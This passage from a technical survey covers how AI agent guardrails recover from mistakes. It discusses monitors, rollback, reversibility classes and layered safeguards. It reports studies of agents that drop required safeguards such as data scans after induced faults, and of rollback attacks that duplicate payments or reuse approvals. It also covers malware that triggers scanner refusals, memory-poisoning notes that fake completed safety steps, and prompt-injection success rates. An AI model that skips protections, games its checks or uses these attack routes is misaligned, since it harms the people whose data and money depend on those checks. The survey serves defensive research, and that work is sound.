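| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step policy, trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Both one-step policies learned from labels on individual actions. The successful one got its labels from a policy that had already learned the long-term consequences of steering, so its training data reflected those consequences even though its own objective did not. Most real tasks have no such teacher, so the other one-step policy is a more realistic comparison. ReGuard reached the goal far more often than that policy did.

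The comparison with general-purpose models is weaker evidence. GPT-5 and GPT-4o received no training on this track, GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason, and both now have successors. A current model might drive much better. The table does show that a small model can learn useful recovery behaviour from text when it has a simulator to practise in.

### Why stopping looked safest

Pandya and colleagues next used ReGuard to protect three other Llama models. ReGuard intervened only when its monitor raised an alarm. They compared it with a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard they had retrained to recognize imminent collisions. This classifier had no recovery policy and ended the run when it detected danger.

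The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but the models reached the goal no more often with it than without it. It ended the simulation before a crash, so the run counted as neither a failure nor a success. A real car would have kept moving, often into a collision. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although the researchers trained it only once.

Software agents can stop more safely than this car, but a guardrail that only blocks can still prevent them from finishing. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tested agents that negotiated sales. One guardrail, ToolGuard, allowed or blocked each proposal and permitted a single retry. It blocked 71 of 74 proposals, and 34 of its 37 retries used up the allowance. A system that also helped the agent find an acceptable proposal completed all 50 negotiations. Both systems prevented every violation the researchers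 observed. ToolGuard might have completed more negotiations if it had allowed more retries.

### Matching the monitor to the recovery policy

Pandya and colleagues added a recovery policy to the stop-only guardrail, but the success rate barely rose with either one-step policy. Even the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way helped little as a backup, because the monitor switched to it too late.

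The dimensions of the track explain why. The obstacles have a radius of 10 metres, and the car's turning circle has a radius of 12 metres. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle must start turning about 8.4 metres before its edge. But the car travels 5 metres between decisions, so a monitor that checks only the next position doesn't raise an alarm until the edge is less than 5 metres away, which is too late for any driver to avoid a crash.

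Pandya and colleagues conclude that developers should train the monitor and the recovery policy together, so that the alarm comes while the recovery policy still has time to act. The right time for the alarm depends on the policy. Suppose the recovery policy in the cart example always removes the second most expensive item. After three wasted removals, it would remove the \$18 and \$15 items and end at \$52, over budget. After two, it would remove the \$18, \$15 and \$12 items and end at \$49. A monitor for this weaker policy must therefore intervene one removal earlier than a monitor for the best policy.

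However, the driving experiment doesn't prove that joint training is necessary. Unlike ReGuard's monitor, the unsuccessful one was trained separately and looked only one step ahead. A separately trained monitor that predicted long-term consequences might have worked. In Shithil and Liu's test, a better monitor greatly reduced unsafe events without any change to the recovery policy. The evidence supports a weaker requirement, that the monitor must predict whether the available recovery policy will succeed. Joint training is one way to achieve this.

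ReGuard meets this requirement only partly. It correctly recognized 99% of the actions from which its recovery policy could keep the car safe, but it raised an alarm for only 56% of the actions after which that policy failed. Yet its judgments of which states were safe agreed almost perfectly with those of the policy that had full access to the simulator. ReGuard had therefore learned fairly well which states an excellent driver could recover from, but it overestimated how often its own recovery policy would succeed. The training equation may contribute to this, because its maximum assumes the best action at every later step.

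*Recovery RL* avoids that assumption by training the critic on the behaviour of the whole system. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) does something similar for walking robots. It trains its critic on the smallest margin that the actual recovery policy reaches in each trial run, so a weaker recovery policy results in a smaller safe set.

A poor match can make an agent perform worse than it would without a monitor. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether a language model agent would fail its task. It scored an example from a failing run higher than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. After an alarm, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On questions that required several steps of research,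 these interventions reduced the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to at most 38.5%.

They explain the result with a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d.$$

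In a small pilot in a simulated household, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%. At those rates, an agent that failed 89% of its tasks would gain about 4.5 percentage points, while one that failed half of them would lose 22. The failures were ordinary ones, not safety violations, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety monitor, and making the monitor more accurate helps little if the agent can't use the correction.

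### Advising a driver

An agent sometimes has to recover by persuading someone else to act. Pandya and colleagues had ReGuard advise a driver simulated by another Llama model. They gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so this test mainly measured how well it phrased the advice.

When ReGuard advised a driver with no special instructions at every step, 84.9% of runs succeeded, compared with 82.4% for the same small model without ReGuard's training. Another driver did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent. With this driver, 53.3% of runs succeeded with ReGuard and 42.9% with the model that lacked its training. The training therefore helped more when the wording mattered, though ReGuard's instructions already included the fact that this driver needed urgency.

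The researchers also let ReGuard speak only when its monitor objected to the driver's intended action.

| Simulated driver | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Failures alone | Failures with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

Both drivers did better than they did alone but worse than with advice at every step, as one would expect from a monitor that misses many dangerous actions. A person might react differently from the simulated driver, and could stop listening after hearing urgent warnings at most steps.

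### Practising without a simulator

Training ReGuard took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping. The need for a simulator that reliably predicts each action's outcome is a bigger obstacle than computation, and Pandya and colleagues name it as a limitation for many kinds of agents. They also trained each guardrail for one fixed definition of failure, and adapting it to a new definition without retraining is an open problem.

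To train the agent that sends an incident report to an auditor, a developer could build a test office with invented patients and auditors. The developer could stage accidents, such as uploading an unredacted report or sending it to the wrong person, and the recovery policy could learn to redact a page or ask a supervisor. A yes-or-no violation signal, as in Recovery RL, would suit this task better than a margin, because it is hard to say how close an upload is to a privacy breach. But the agent would learn only about the kinds of mistakes the developer thought to stage, and in a real office some of its actions would be difficult or impossible to undo.

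## Undoing actions an agent has already taken

A recovery policy moves the agent forward to a safe state, which may differ from the state before the mistake. For example, a car that swerves around an obstacle does not return to its old position. In software, an agent can sometimes restore the earlier state instead.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent could either steer forward or restore an earlier state. The agent installs a routine software update without knowing that attackers control the vendor's server, and the computer joins a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that attack websites. The agent could steer forward by disconnecting the computer and stopping the malicious process, or it could restore the whole system from a backup, which would discard everything the user had done since the backup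 was made. Neither option would undo the attack traffic already sent.

People disagree about which kind of recovery is best. In 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans, they tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model was then trained on these judgments to choose among an agent's candidate plans. On 50 recovery tasks, it still beat the unaided agent by 120 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. The tests assumed that the agent already knew harm had occurred.

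### Rollback and compensation

Rollback restores an earlier state of the world, while compensation offsets an effect that cannot be reversed exactly. If an agent books a flight by mistake and cancels it for a fee, it has compensated for the booking rather than rolled it back, because the traveller still has to pay the fee.

Database engineers have long used compensation for work that takes too long to run as one transaction. In the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, each step has a compensating step, and after a failure the system runs these in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built on similar ideas. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found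 a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects on the outside world.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context from the state of the world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting the latest messages, but whether it can undo changes to the world depends on what the agent did.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

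Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of which employees lost access to a system meets the first condition, but an agent without permission to grant access cannot use the log to restore theirs.

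The information needed to undo an action has to be saved before the agent acts, because deleting a database, for example, also destroys the information needed to rebuild it. Tools in *CoAgent* (2026) therefore have one part that saves this information, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it. For a database deletion, the first part saves the database's structure and every row. Tools that send external emails or make payments have no reversing part, so the system marks them as unrecoverable and holds their calls until the agents ahead in the order have committed their work.

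### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. The examples use SQLite, a small database, and Git, which records successive versions of files.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | `read_query` reads rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | `git_commit` records a new version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | `create_table` adds a table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
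| R3, hard to recover | `git_reset` clears the changes selected for the next version | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | `write_query` changes rows in a database | Never act without authorization |

Creating a table is compensable but not fully reversible, because removing the table can leave a trace. SQLite keeps an empty internal table if the removed table numbered its rows automatically. A `write_query` call is irreversible by default because the change takes effect at once and nothing saves the old values.

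The worst effect of a call determines its class, and a call that the system doesn't recognize is R4. A developer can lower the class of a database change or a file edit by saving the earlier state first. The system must confirm the save before the call runs, and if the save fails, the original class applies. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted.

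A registry applies these classes to 536 tools. It rates 333 of them R0, meaning they change nothing, and more than half of the rest (115 of 203) R4, meaning irreversible. These ratings are drafts written with AI assistance. The only reviewer, Sufi, rated 148 tools, approving AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of them. Even so, Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. Only one of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable kept that rating. Developers should therefore test an undo before letting an agent rely on it.

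### Counting the approvals

To find out what such a policy would catch, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from two public agent tests. Their gate tracks the session, so once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. They compared this gate with a simpler rule that distinguishes only reading from writing, and counted the calls for which each would have required a person's approval.

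In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and could be traced to a particular action. The gate would have required approval for that action in all 29, and the read/write rule in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have made 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the read/write rule. However, all 11 additional cases depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak rather than as ordinary reading. This is a reasonable precaution, since the address an agent requests can itself contain stolen data.

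Both rules often require a person's approval. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the gate without an approval request. The replay can't show whether people would have refused the attacks, and someone who sees requests in most tasks may start approving them without reading them.

### When an undo destroys later work

Restoring a snapshot is safe only if nobody has changed anything since. Suppose an agent wrongly edits the second paragraph of a shared report, and a colleague then corrects the fifth. Restoring the whole file from the snapshot removes both changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, each on four versions of a text file, and each method gave the same result on all four versions.

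| Method | No later edit | Later edit elsewhere | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole snapshot | Restored | Later edit lost | Later edit lost |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged | Restored | No undo, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |
| Merge the saved, edited and current versions | Restored | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |

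The same problem occurred in databases. When someone had added a row to a table that the agent created, removing the table also destroyed that row. The database was back in its original state, so a test that checked only for that would have counted the removal as a success. For rows the agent changed, a safer method is to save the old value and write it back only if the row still contains the agent's value.

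Git's undo failed in two ways. The documented command steps back one version, so when a colleague had recorded a version after the agent's, it removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. The second failure came when the agent had committed during a merge, which combines two lines of work. The undo restored the files but not the markers of the unfinished merge, so Git would treat the next commit as an ordinary one. These small tests, with one change at a time, don't measure how often undo fails in practice, but they show that a command that correctly undoes an action in one situation can be harmful in another.

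### Rewinding the agent and its workspace together

Restoring the world alone can confuse an agent, because its context still describes files that no longer exist. Restoring only the context is worse, since the agent forgets changes that are still there. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore both. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint

$$d_t=(c_t,\,s_t),$$

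where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ the contents of its workspace folder. An agent that is stuck can ask for a list of checkpoints and choose one. The system then returns the folder and the conversation to that point, using recorded results instead of running the earlier commands again.

The agent may keep only a summary of the abandoned attempt, which it writes before rewinding. The summary can include ideas that proved wrong and alternatives worth trying. Summaries from successive rewinds accumulate.

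In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and in 26 restarts it never met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the mistake, kept the repairs and finished the task.

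Zhuang and colleagues compared these approaches on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4.

| Approach | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Continue, with a safety check before each action | 34.1% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the workspace | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
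| AgentRewind without the summary | 51.2% |

Rewinding only the context did worse than not rewinding at all. In a separate test, agents resumed from 50 failed runs and completed 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

The low score for safety checks is weak evidence about safety, because the test measured completed tasks and didn't count the harm that the checks prevented. The monitor was also a small model that blocked any action when its own reply was unreadable. With GPT-5.4 mini, the same monitor made little difference to task success.

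*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent request a rollback but leaves the decision to a reviewer, which is another call to the same model. The reviewer also checks progress at intervals, sooner if the run looks doubtful. If it approves a rollback, a selector finds the stretch of the run where things went wrong, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch from which the agent can avoid the same failure. Choosing the latest one preserves as much good work as possible.

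Their method also has stricter rules about memory. The agent keeps the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an analysis of the latest failure, but no claims about the present. If it found a key in a drawer, picked it up and then rolled back to before the search, it is allowed to remember that the drawer held a key, but not "I have the key", which is now false. The failure analysis must also state the conditions under which something failed, because a note that an action "does not work" could stop the agent from trying it anywhere in the next attempt.

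On three benchmarks covering household tasks, science experiments and research questions, average success was 47.00% with Qwen3-14B, 69.43% with DeepSeek-V3 and 76.54% with Qwen3.8-27B, which is 3.09, 6.57 and 3.04 percentage points higher than the best competing method for each model. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded 76.75% of the time, compared with 70.48% without rollback and 69.37% without notes.

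The evaluations of both methods mainly measure task success, and an agent that completes more tasks isn't necessarily safer. Neither method can undo effects outside the environment it controls. If an agent emails a client and then rewinds, the client still has the email, and the agent may send it again unless its notes mention it. Attackers can exploit this mismatch between the agent's restored state and the outside world.

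### Learning which steps can be reversed

The reversibility classes depend on people or models labelling each tool. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, had a program learn reversibility from experience instead. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it estimates the probability $\Phi(s,a)$ of returning to $s$ within $K$ steps. After each trial, it updates the estimate by

$$\Phi(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\Phi(s,a)+\alpha\,y,$$

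where $y$ is 1 if the program returned in time and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. The program receives a penalty for actions with a low $\Phi$. Separately, if an action turns out much worse than expected, the simulator puts the program back where it was.

In a grid world with a cliff, falls dropped from 2.209 to 0.004 per episode. In a simulated taxi, illegal pick-ups and drop-offs dropped from 110.2 to 0.07. But the learned estimate contributed none of this improvement. Rollback alone did as well or slightly better, and the penalty alone did worse than ordinary learning, with 2.378 falls per episode.

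The taxi program also needed 111.5 rollbacks per episode, nearly the same as the number of illegal actions without the method. It had probably not learned to avoid these actions, and the simulator just reversed them. Learned recovery policies for robots have a similar limitation, since their safety filters must stay on after training. A real robot also cannot undo a fall from a cliff. The estimate would also be misleading in an office, where a file can be restored to its earlier contents even though a stranger has already read it.

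### Deciding which actions to check first

An undo is useful only if someone notices the mistake in time. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is a mistake, $d$ the probability of noticing while it can still be undone, $U$ the cost of undoing it and $H$ the harm if it stands. Acting without a check then costs, on average,

$$p\,\bigl[d\,U+(1-d)\,H\bigr].$$

Checking an agent's action beforehand is worthwhile if the check would reliably catch mistakes and takes less time than dealing with them afterward, averaged over all actions. Suppose 2% of an agent's edits to a private draft are wrong, people notice 90% of those in time, undoing one takes 5 minutes, and missing one wastes an hour. Mistakes then take up about 13 seconds per edit on average, which is less than the time needed to approve an edit. If 2% of uploads disclose personal data, nobody can undo a disclosure, and each causes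 50 hours of work, the average is an hour per upload.

Designers can rely on recovery for reversible actions if the system saves the earlier state and can restore it without losing later work. Disclosing information, making a payment and deleting data that has no copy all need a check beforehand. Payments need one even when a refund is possible, because the refund often depends on the recipient and may not repair what happened in the meantime.

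Some irreversible actions, such as sending an email, can also be delayed. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. When the task is ready, the system checks everything together, including which data went into which message. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

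Checking the whole task catches problems that no single call reveals. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may leak the key. The researchers built 45 risky workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. Cordon stopped every harmful effect in time, while rules based on existing defences stopped 14. Cordon's success rate on other risks could be lower.

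For the agent that sends an incident report to an auditor, the rule gives the following treatment.

| Step | Class | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Open and scan the report | R0 | Run it, and record that the agent has read personal data |
| Redact page 40 in a private copy | R1 | Run it and keep the original |
| Replace the original with the redacted copy | R4, or R1 with a saved copy | Save the original first, and restore it only if nobody has edited the file since |
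| Give the auditor an account | R3 | Ask a person |
| Upload the report | R4 | Hold it until the scan and the authorization check have passed for this exact file and recipient |

A person needs to decide whether to upload the file only when the scan is uncertain or the recipient is new. If the agent notices that it has redacted the wrong paragraph, it can start again without asking anyone. If the wrong file still reaches the auditor, the agent can revoke the link, ask the auditor to delete the file, and alert the company's privacy officer, who may have to inform the patient.

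## Testing both strategies against attackers

The calculation for the auditor's report assumes that mistakes happen at random, but an attacker looks for the requests, files and failures that a safety measure handles worst.

Early refusal relies on one decision. If that decision is wrong and the model's refusal is shallow, nothing later stops the answer. Recovery adds later chances to catch the harm, but it also adds behaviour that an attacker can trigger. The system may retry, replan, restore a checkpoint, discard a draft or switch models, and each of these can fail differently.

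### Agents that plan around a failed check

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who gives the agent no instructions and only causes a temporary failure in a protective service, such as the scanner that checks a report for personal data. The agent then looks for another way to finish its task and may find one that skips the scan.

The researchers gave seven models 12 tasks that each required a safeguard. Depending on the task, the agent had to keep a copy of a file before changing it, scan a report and confirm authorization before uploading it, or validate its access before querying a database. The table covers the runs that ended normally.

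| Condition | Runs | Protection missing for any reason | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Faults aimed at the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Agents dropped a protection after a fault in 50 runs, and they still completed the task in 39 of them. A test that measured only task success would have counted those 39 as good recoveries. The gap between 41 and 9 is partly due to the agents running into the two kinds of fault at different rates.

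A third of the runs lacked a protection even when nothing failed (first row), which is a larger problem than the attack. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it worked without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults.

Clearer error messages didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment with four of the models, changing the service's reported status between failed, incomplete and unknown made no consistent difference. In 68 runs, the agent kept planning unprotected operations after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. Repeated failures made some models worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped a protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times, but Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

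### Requirements attached to effects

ARGUS, a defence by Ma and colleagues, attaches each security requirement to an effect, such as uploading a file, rather than to a plan. The agent can change its plan any number of times, but no tool can upload the file until the requirements for uploading are met.

ARGUS has three parts. The first tracks which requirements are still outstanding. If $O(a,s)$ is the set of requirements for action $a$ in state $s$, the outstanding ones are

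$$U=\{\,o\in O(a,s)\;:\;\text{no valid evidence for } o \text{ in state } s\,\}.$$

The evidence applies only to one requester, one destination and the exact contents of one file. If the scanner fails after the agent has confirmed the auditor's authorization, the authorization still counts and only the scan is outstanding. If the agent edits the file after a successful scan, it must scan it again.

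The second part tests a proposed recovery plan on copies of the files. It accepts a plan that copies a file before editing it and rejects one that edits the file first, although both plans use the same tools and leave a backup. The third part checks the requirements again right before each effect, because someone may have changed the file or withdrawn the authorization since the plan passed. It also checks tool calls that aren't part of a plan. The planner therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, as in black-box Simplex.

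Ma and colleagues compared no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance on how to meet the missing requirement. All 97 violations happened without enforcement, and none happened in the 576 runs with it. A gate that every effect has to pass through should achieve this, so the result mainly confirms that the gate worked for the tools it covered. ARGUS can't protect a tool that the developer never connected to it.

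Guidance helped some models finish their work. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 25.7% of its tasks with blocking alone and 63.6% with guidance, though the confidence interval for the gain reached zero. DeepSeek Flash rose from 77.8% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly everything with blocking alone, so it had little room to improve, and Qwen Plus gained less. The agents executed only 21 validated plans, so most of the benefit probably came from the guidance rather than from trying plans out in advance.

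A separate scripted test changed the agent's authority after the agent had made its plan, for example by revoking a permission. A version of ARGUS that treated authority as fixed for the session let through all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority. A version that rechecked authority before each effect rejected all 112.

### Payments and permissions after a rollback

Restoring a checkpoint can create a security problem even when the restoration works perfectly. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob \$500 and then contacts a service that Bob controls. The service makes the agent crash, and the software restores it to the moment before the payment. The agent pays again, so Bob receives \$1,000.

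Banks normally recognize a repeated request by its reference number. An ordinary program sends the same number when it retries, but a language model rewrites the request and may generate a different number. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restorations led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restoration led to none.

A rollback can also revive a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. A dishonest employee could later return the agent to the moment after the approval and tell it to delete a different customer's data. This attack worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a record of used approvals.

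The proposed defence, ACRFence, records every irreversible effect outside the agent. After a restoration, a language model compares each new call with the record, ignoring details such as reference numbers that change between attempts. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running the call. If the purpose differs, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. It also warns the agent about approvals the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built this defence, and they note that an attacker might deceive the comparison model. Their server-side record of used approvals is simpler and has some supporting evidence, though only from a very small test.

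Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five widely used agent frameworks without a language model and found related faults. Each framework handled interrupted work differently. CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, a single human approval usually triggered the action once for each process. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before anything runs, so only one can proceed.

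### False alarms provoked on purpose

Attackers can also exploit a safeguard's false alarms. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that adversarial prompts or poisoned training data could make a safeguard block a legitimate user's requests.

Malware now exploits early refusal. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that begins with text resembling prohibited material about weapons. The text is unrelated to what the malware does and is meant to make an AI scanner refuse before it reports on the code below. If the scanning system treats a missing answer as a clean result, the malware gets through.

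Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup, and Gemini's blocked it in the developer interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and identified the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code correctly before the guardrail replaced its analysis with a refusal. These results reflect guardrail settings in June 2026, which companies adjust often.

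Cohen recommends treating a refusal as no result and passing the file to another kind of check. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), fixed detection rules and checks on the program's behaviour still work against malware that contains forbidden text. Euronews' *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?* (2026) suggests that defenders may also be able to use such text to make an attacking AI system refuse.

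When an attacker deliberately triggers a safety alarm, the damage is usually smaller in a system that recovers than in one that refuses, because the user still gets an answer. However, if the system recovers by switching to a weaker model, the switch can affect the rest of the task.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes another way an alarm can persist. Its safeguard steers a model toward refusal when a detector fires. The detector also rates text written after a flagged prompt as harmful, so a check on every token would keep firing and push all answers toward refusal. The method therefore checks each prompt only once and ignores evidence that appears later. A recovery system that keeps checking needs a limit on resets and retries, and a safe final response for when it reaches that limit.

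### What refusals and resets reveal

A refusal shows an attacker which requests to reword, and a visible reset also shows roughly where the draft became unacceptable. Hiding the draft doesn't remove this signal completely, because an attacker can still measure the delay. In the earlier leaflet example, a reset followed by a new leaflet takes 6.5 seconds longer than an answer without a reset.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested how much an attacker can do with such information. An automated attacker planted notes in an agent's memory claiming that a safety step was already complete, and a filter checked the notes' wording for signs of forgery. The attacker had access to the signals the filter used, and after each attempt it received feedback on whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had rejected it. On every model, the attacker succeeded as often as it did without the filter.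 The successful notes were ordinary sentences that a real agent might write, so a stricter filter would have rejected genuine notes as well. Evidence of what the tools did, like the evidence ARGUS keeps, doesn't have this weakness.

Developers can limit what attackers learn from each refusal. AdvGuard, the defence in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), gives the same short denial every time and looks for patterns across a series of queries. In tests on four small models, it protected hidden instructions better than a filter did when attacks adjusted to earlier responses. Willison reports that the risk of probing was also one reason Anthropic at first hid some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

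Randomising responses offers little protection. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against copying classifiers, points out that an attacker can average out fresh randomness by repeating the same query. A fixed response to each input reveals nothing more when the query is repeated. Likewise, if a monitor's verdict varies at random, an attacker can resend a blocked request until it passes.

### The arithmetic of layers and attempts

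Developers often combine early refusal with later checks, expecting one layer to catch what another misses. Suppose the first layer misses 5% of attacks and the second misses 10%. If the misses are independent, $0.05\times0.10=0.5\%$ of attacks get past both layers. But if every attack that passes the first layer also passes the second, 5% get past both, the same as with the first layer alone.

The cases in between depend on the correlation $\rho$ between the two layers' misses:

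$$P=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates and $P$ is the share of attacks that both layers miss. With these miss rates, $\rho$ cannot exceed 0.69. If an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is $1-(1-P)^n$.

| Correlation | Both layers miss | Success within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
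| 0 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 22.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets are far easier to attack successfully than others. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, attackers who hid instructions in the material it read succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

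Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that the same kind of attack on Claude Opus 4.6, its successor, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

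Limiting an attacker's attempts can help as much as improving a layer. If both layers together miss 0.5% of attacks and the operator closes an account after three blocked attempts, the attacker's chance of success per account is about 1.5%, compared with 39.4% over 100 attempts. The benefit is smaller if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

### Testing whether layers miss the same attacks

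To measure the correlation between the layers' misses, testers have to run every layer on the same harmful cases, including cases that an earlier layer would have stopped. They then compare the share of cases that all layers miss with the product of the individual miss rates.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards separately and together on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But two language model judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, almost five times the expected 1.1%. The correlation between their errors was about 0.43.

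A layer's own accuracy poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. These figures count an action sent to a person for review as a miss. Several of Yang's conclusions changed when such actions counted as caught, so testers need to know whether a person will review them.

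A system also cannot rely on disagreement between its monitors to reveal their errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents that sorted cases by urgency were both wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. More than half of the combined system's errors occurred when the two agents agreed.

Two safeguards can miss the same attacks because they share a flaw, or because some harmful requests are easier to get a model to fulfill than others. To measure the second effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards. Successes in the two runs correlated at 0.62. Among seven safeguards, no pair's misses correlated clearly above that level, so the experiment couldn't show that any pair shared a weakness beyond some requests being easier.

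They also distinguish three questions that testers often confuse. The first is whether attackers can get the same harmful content past each safeguard using a different prompt for each. The second is whether the same prompt gets past both, which the formula for $P$ describes. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the complete system, which can't be determined from the other two measurements. When Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the complete system's performance from separate tests of its parts, they underestimated how often attacks would succeed and how often the system would refuse harmless requests. In one test, they predicted that it would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

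### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Testing a defence on a fixed collection of attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. One of the seven safeguards, a classifier that read the model's activations, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimized against it. Another, a separate guard model, reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but a different kind, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time.

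NIST, the US standards agency, likewise recommends that evaluations of agents adapt to new defences and allow several attempts. The attack designed to prevent resets was such a test for backtracking. Testing a monitor that reads activations requires an attacker who optimizes against its score, and testing a system with visible refusals requires one who learns from them.

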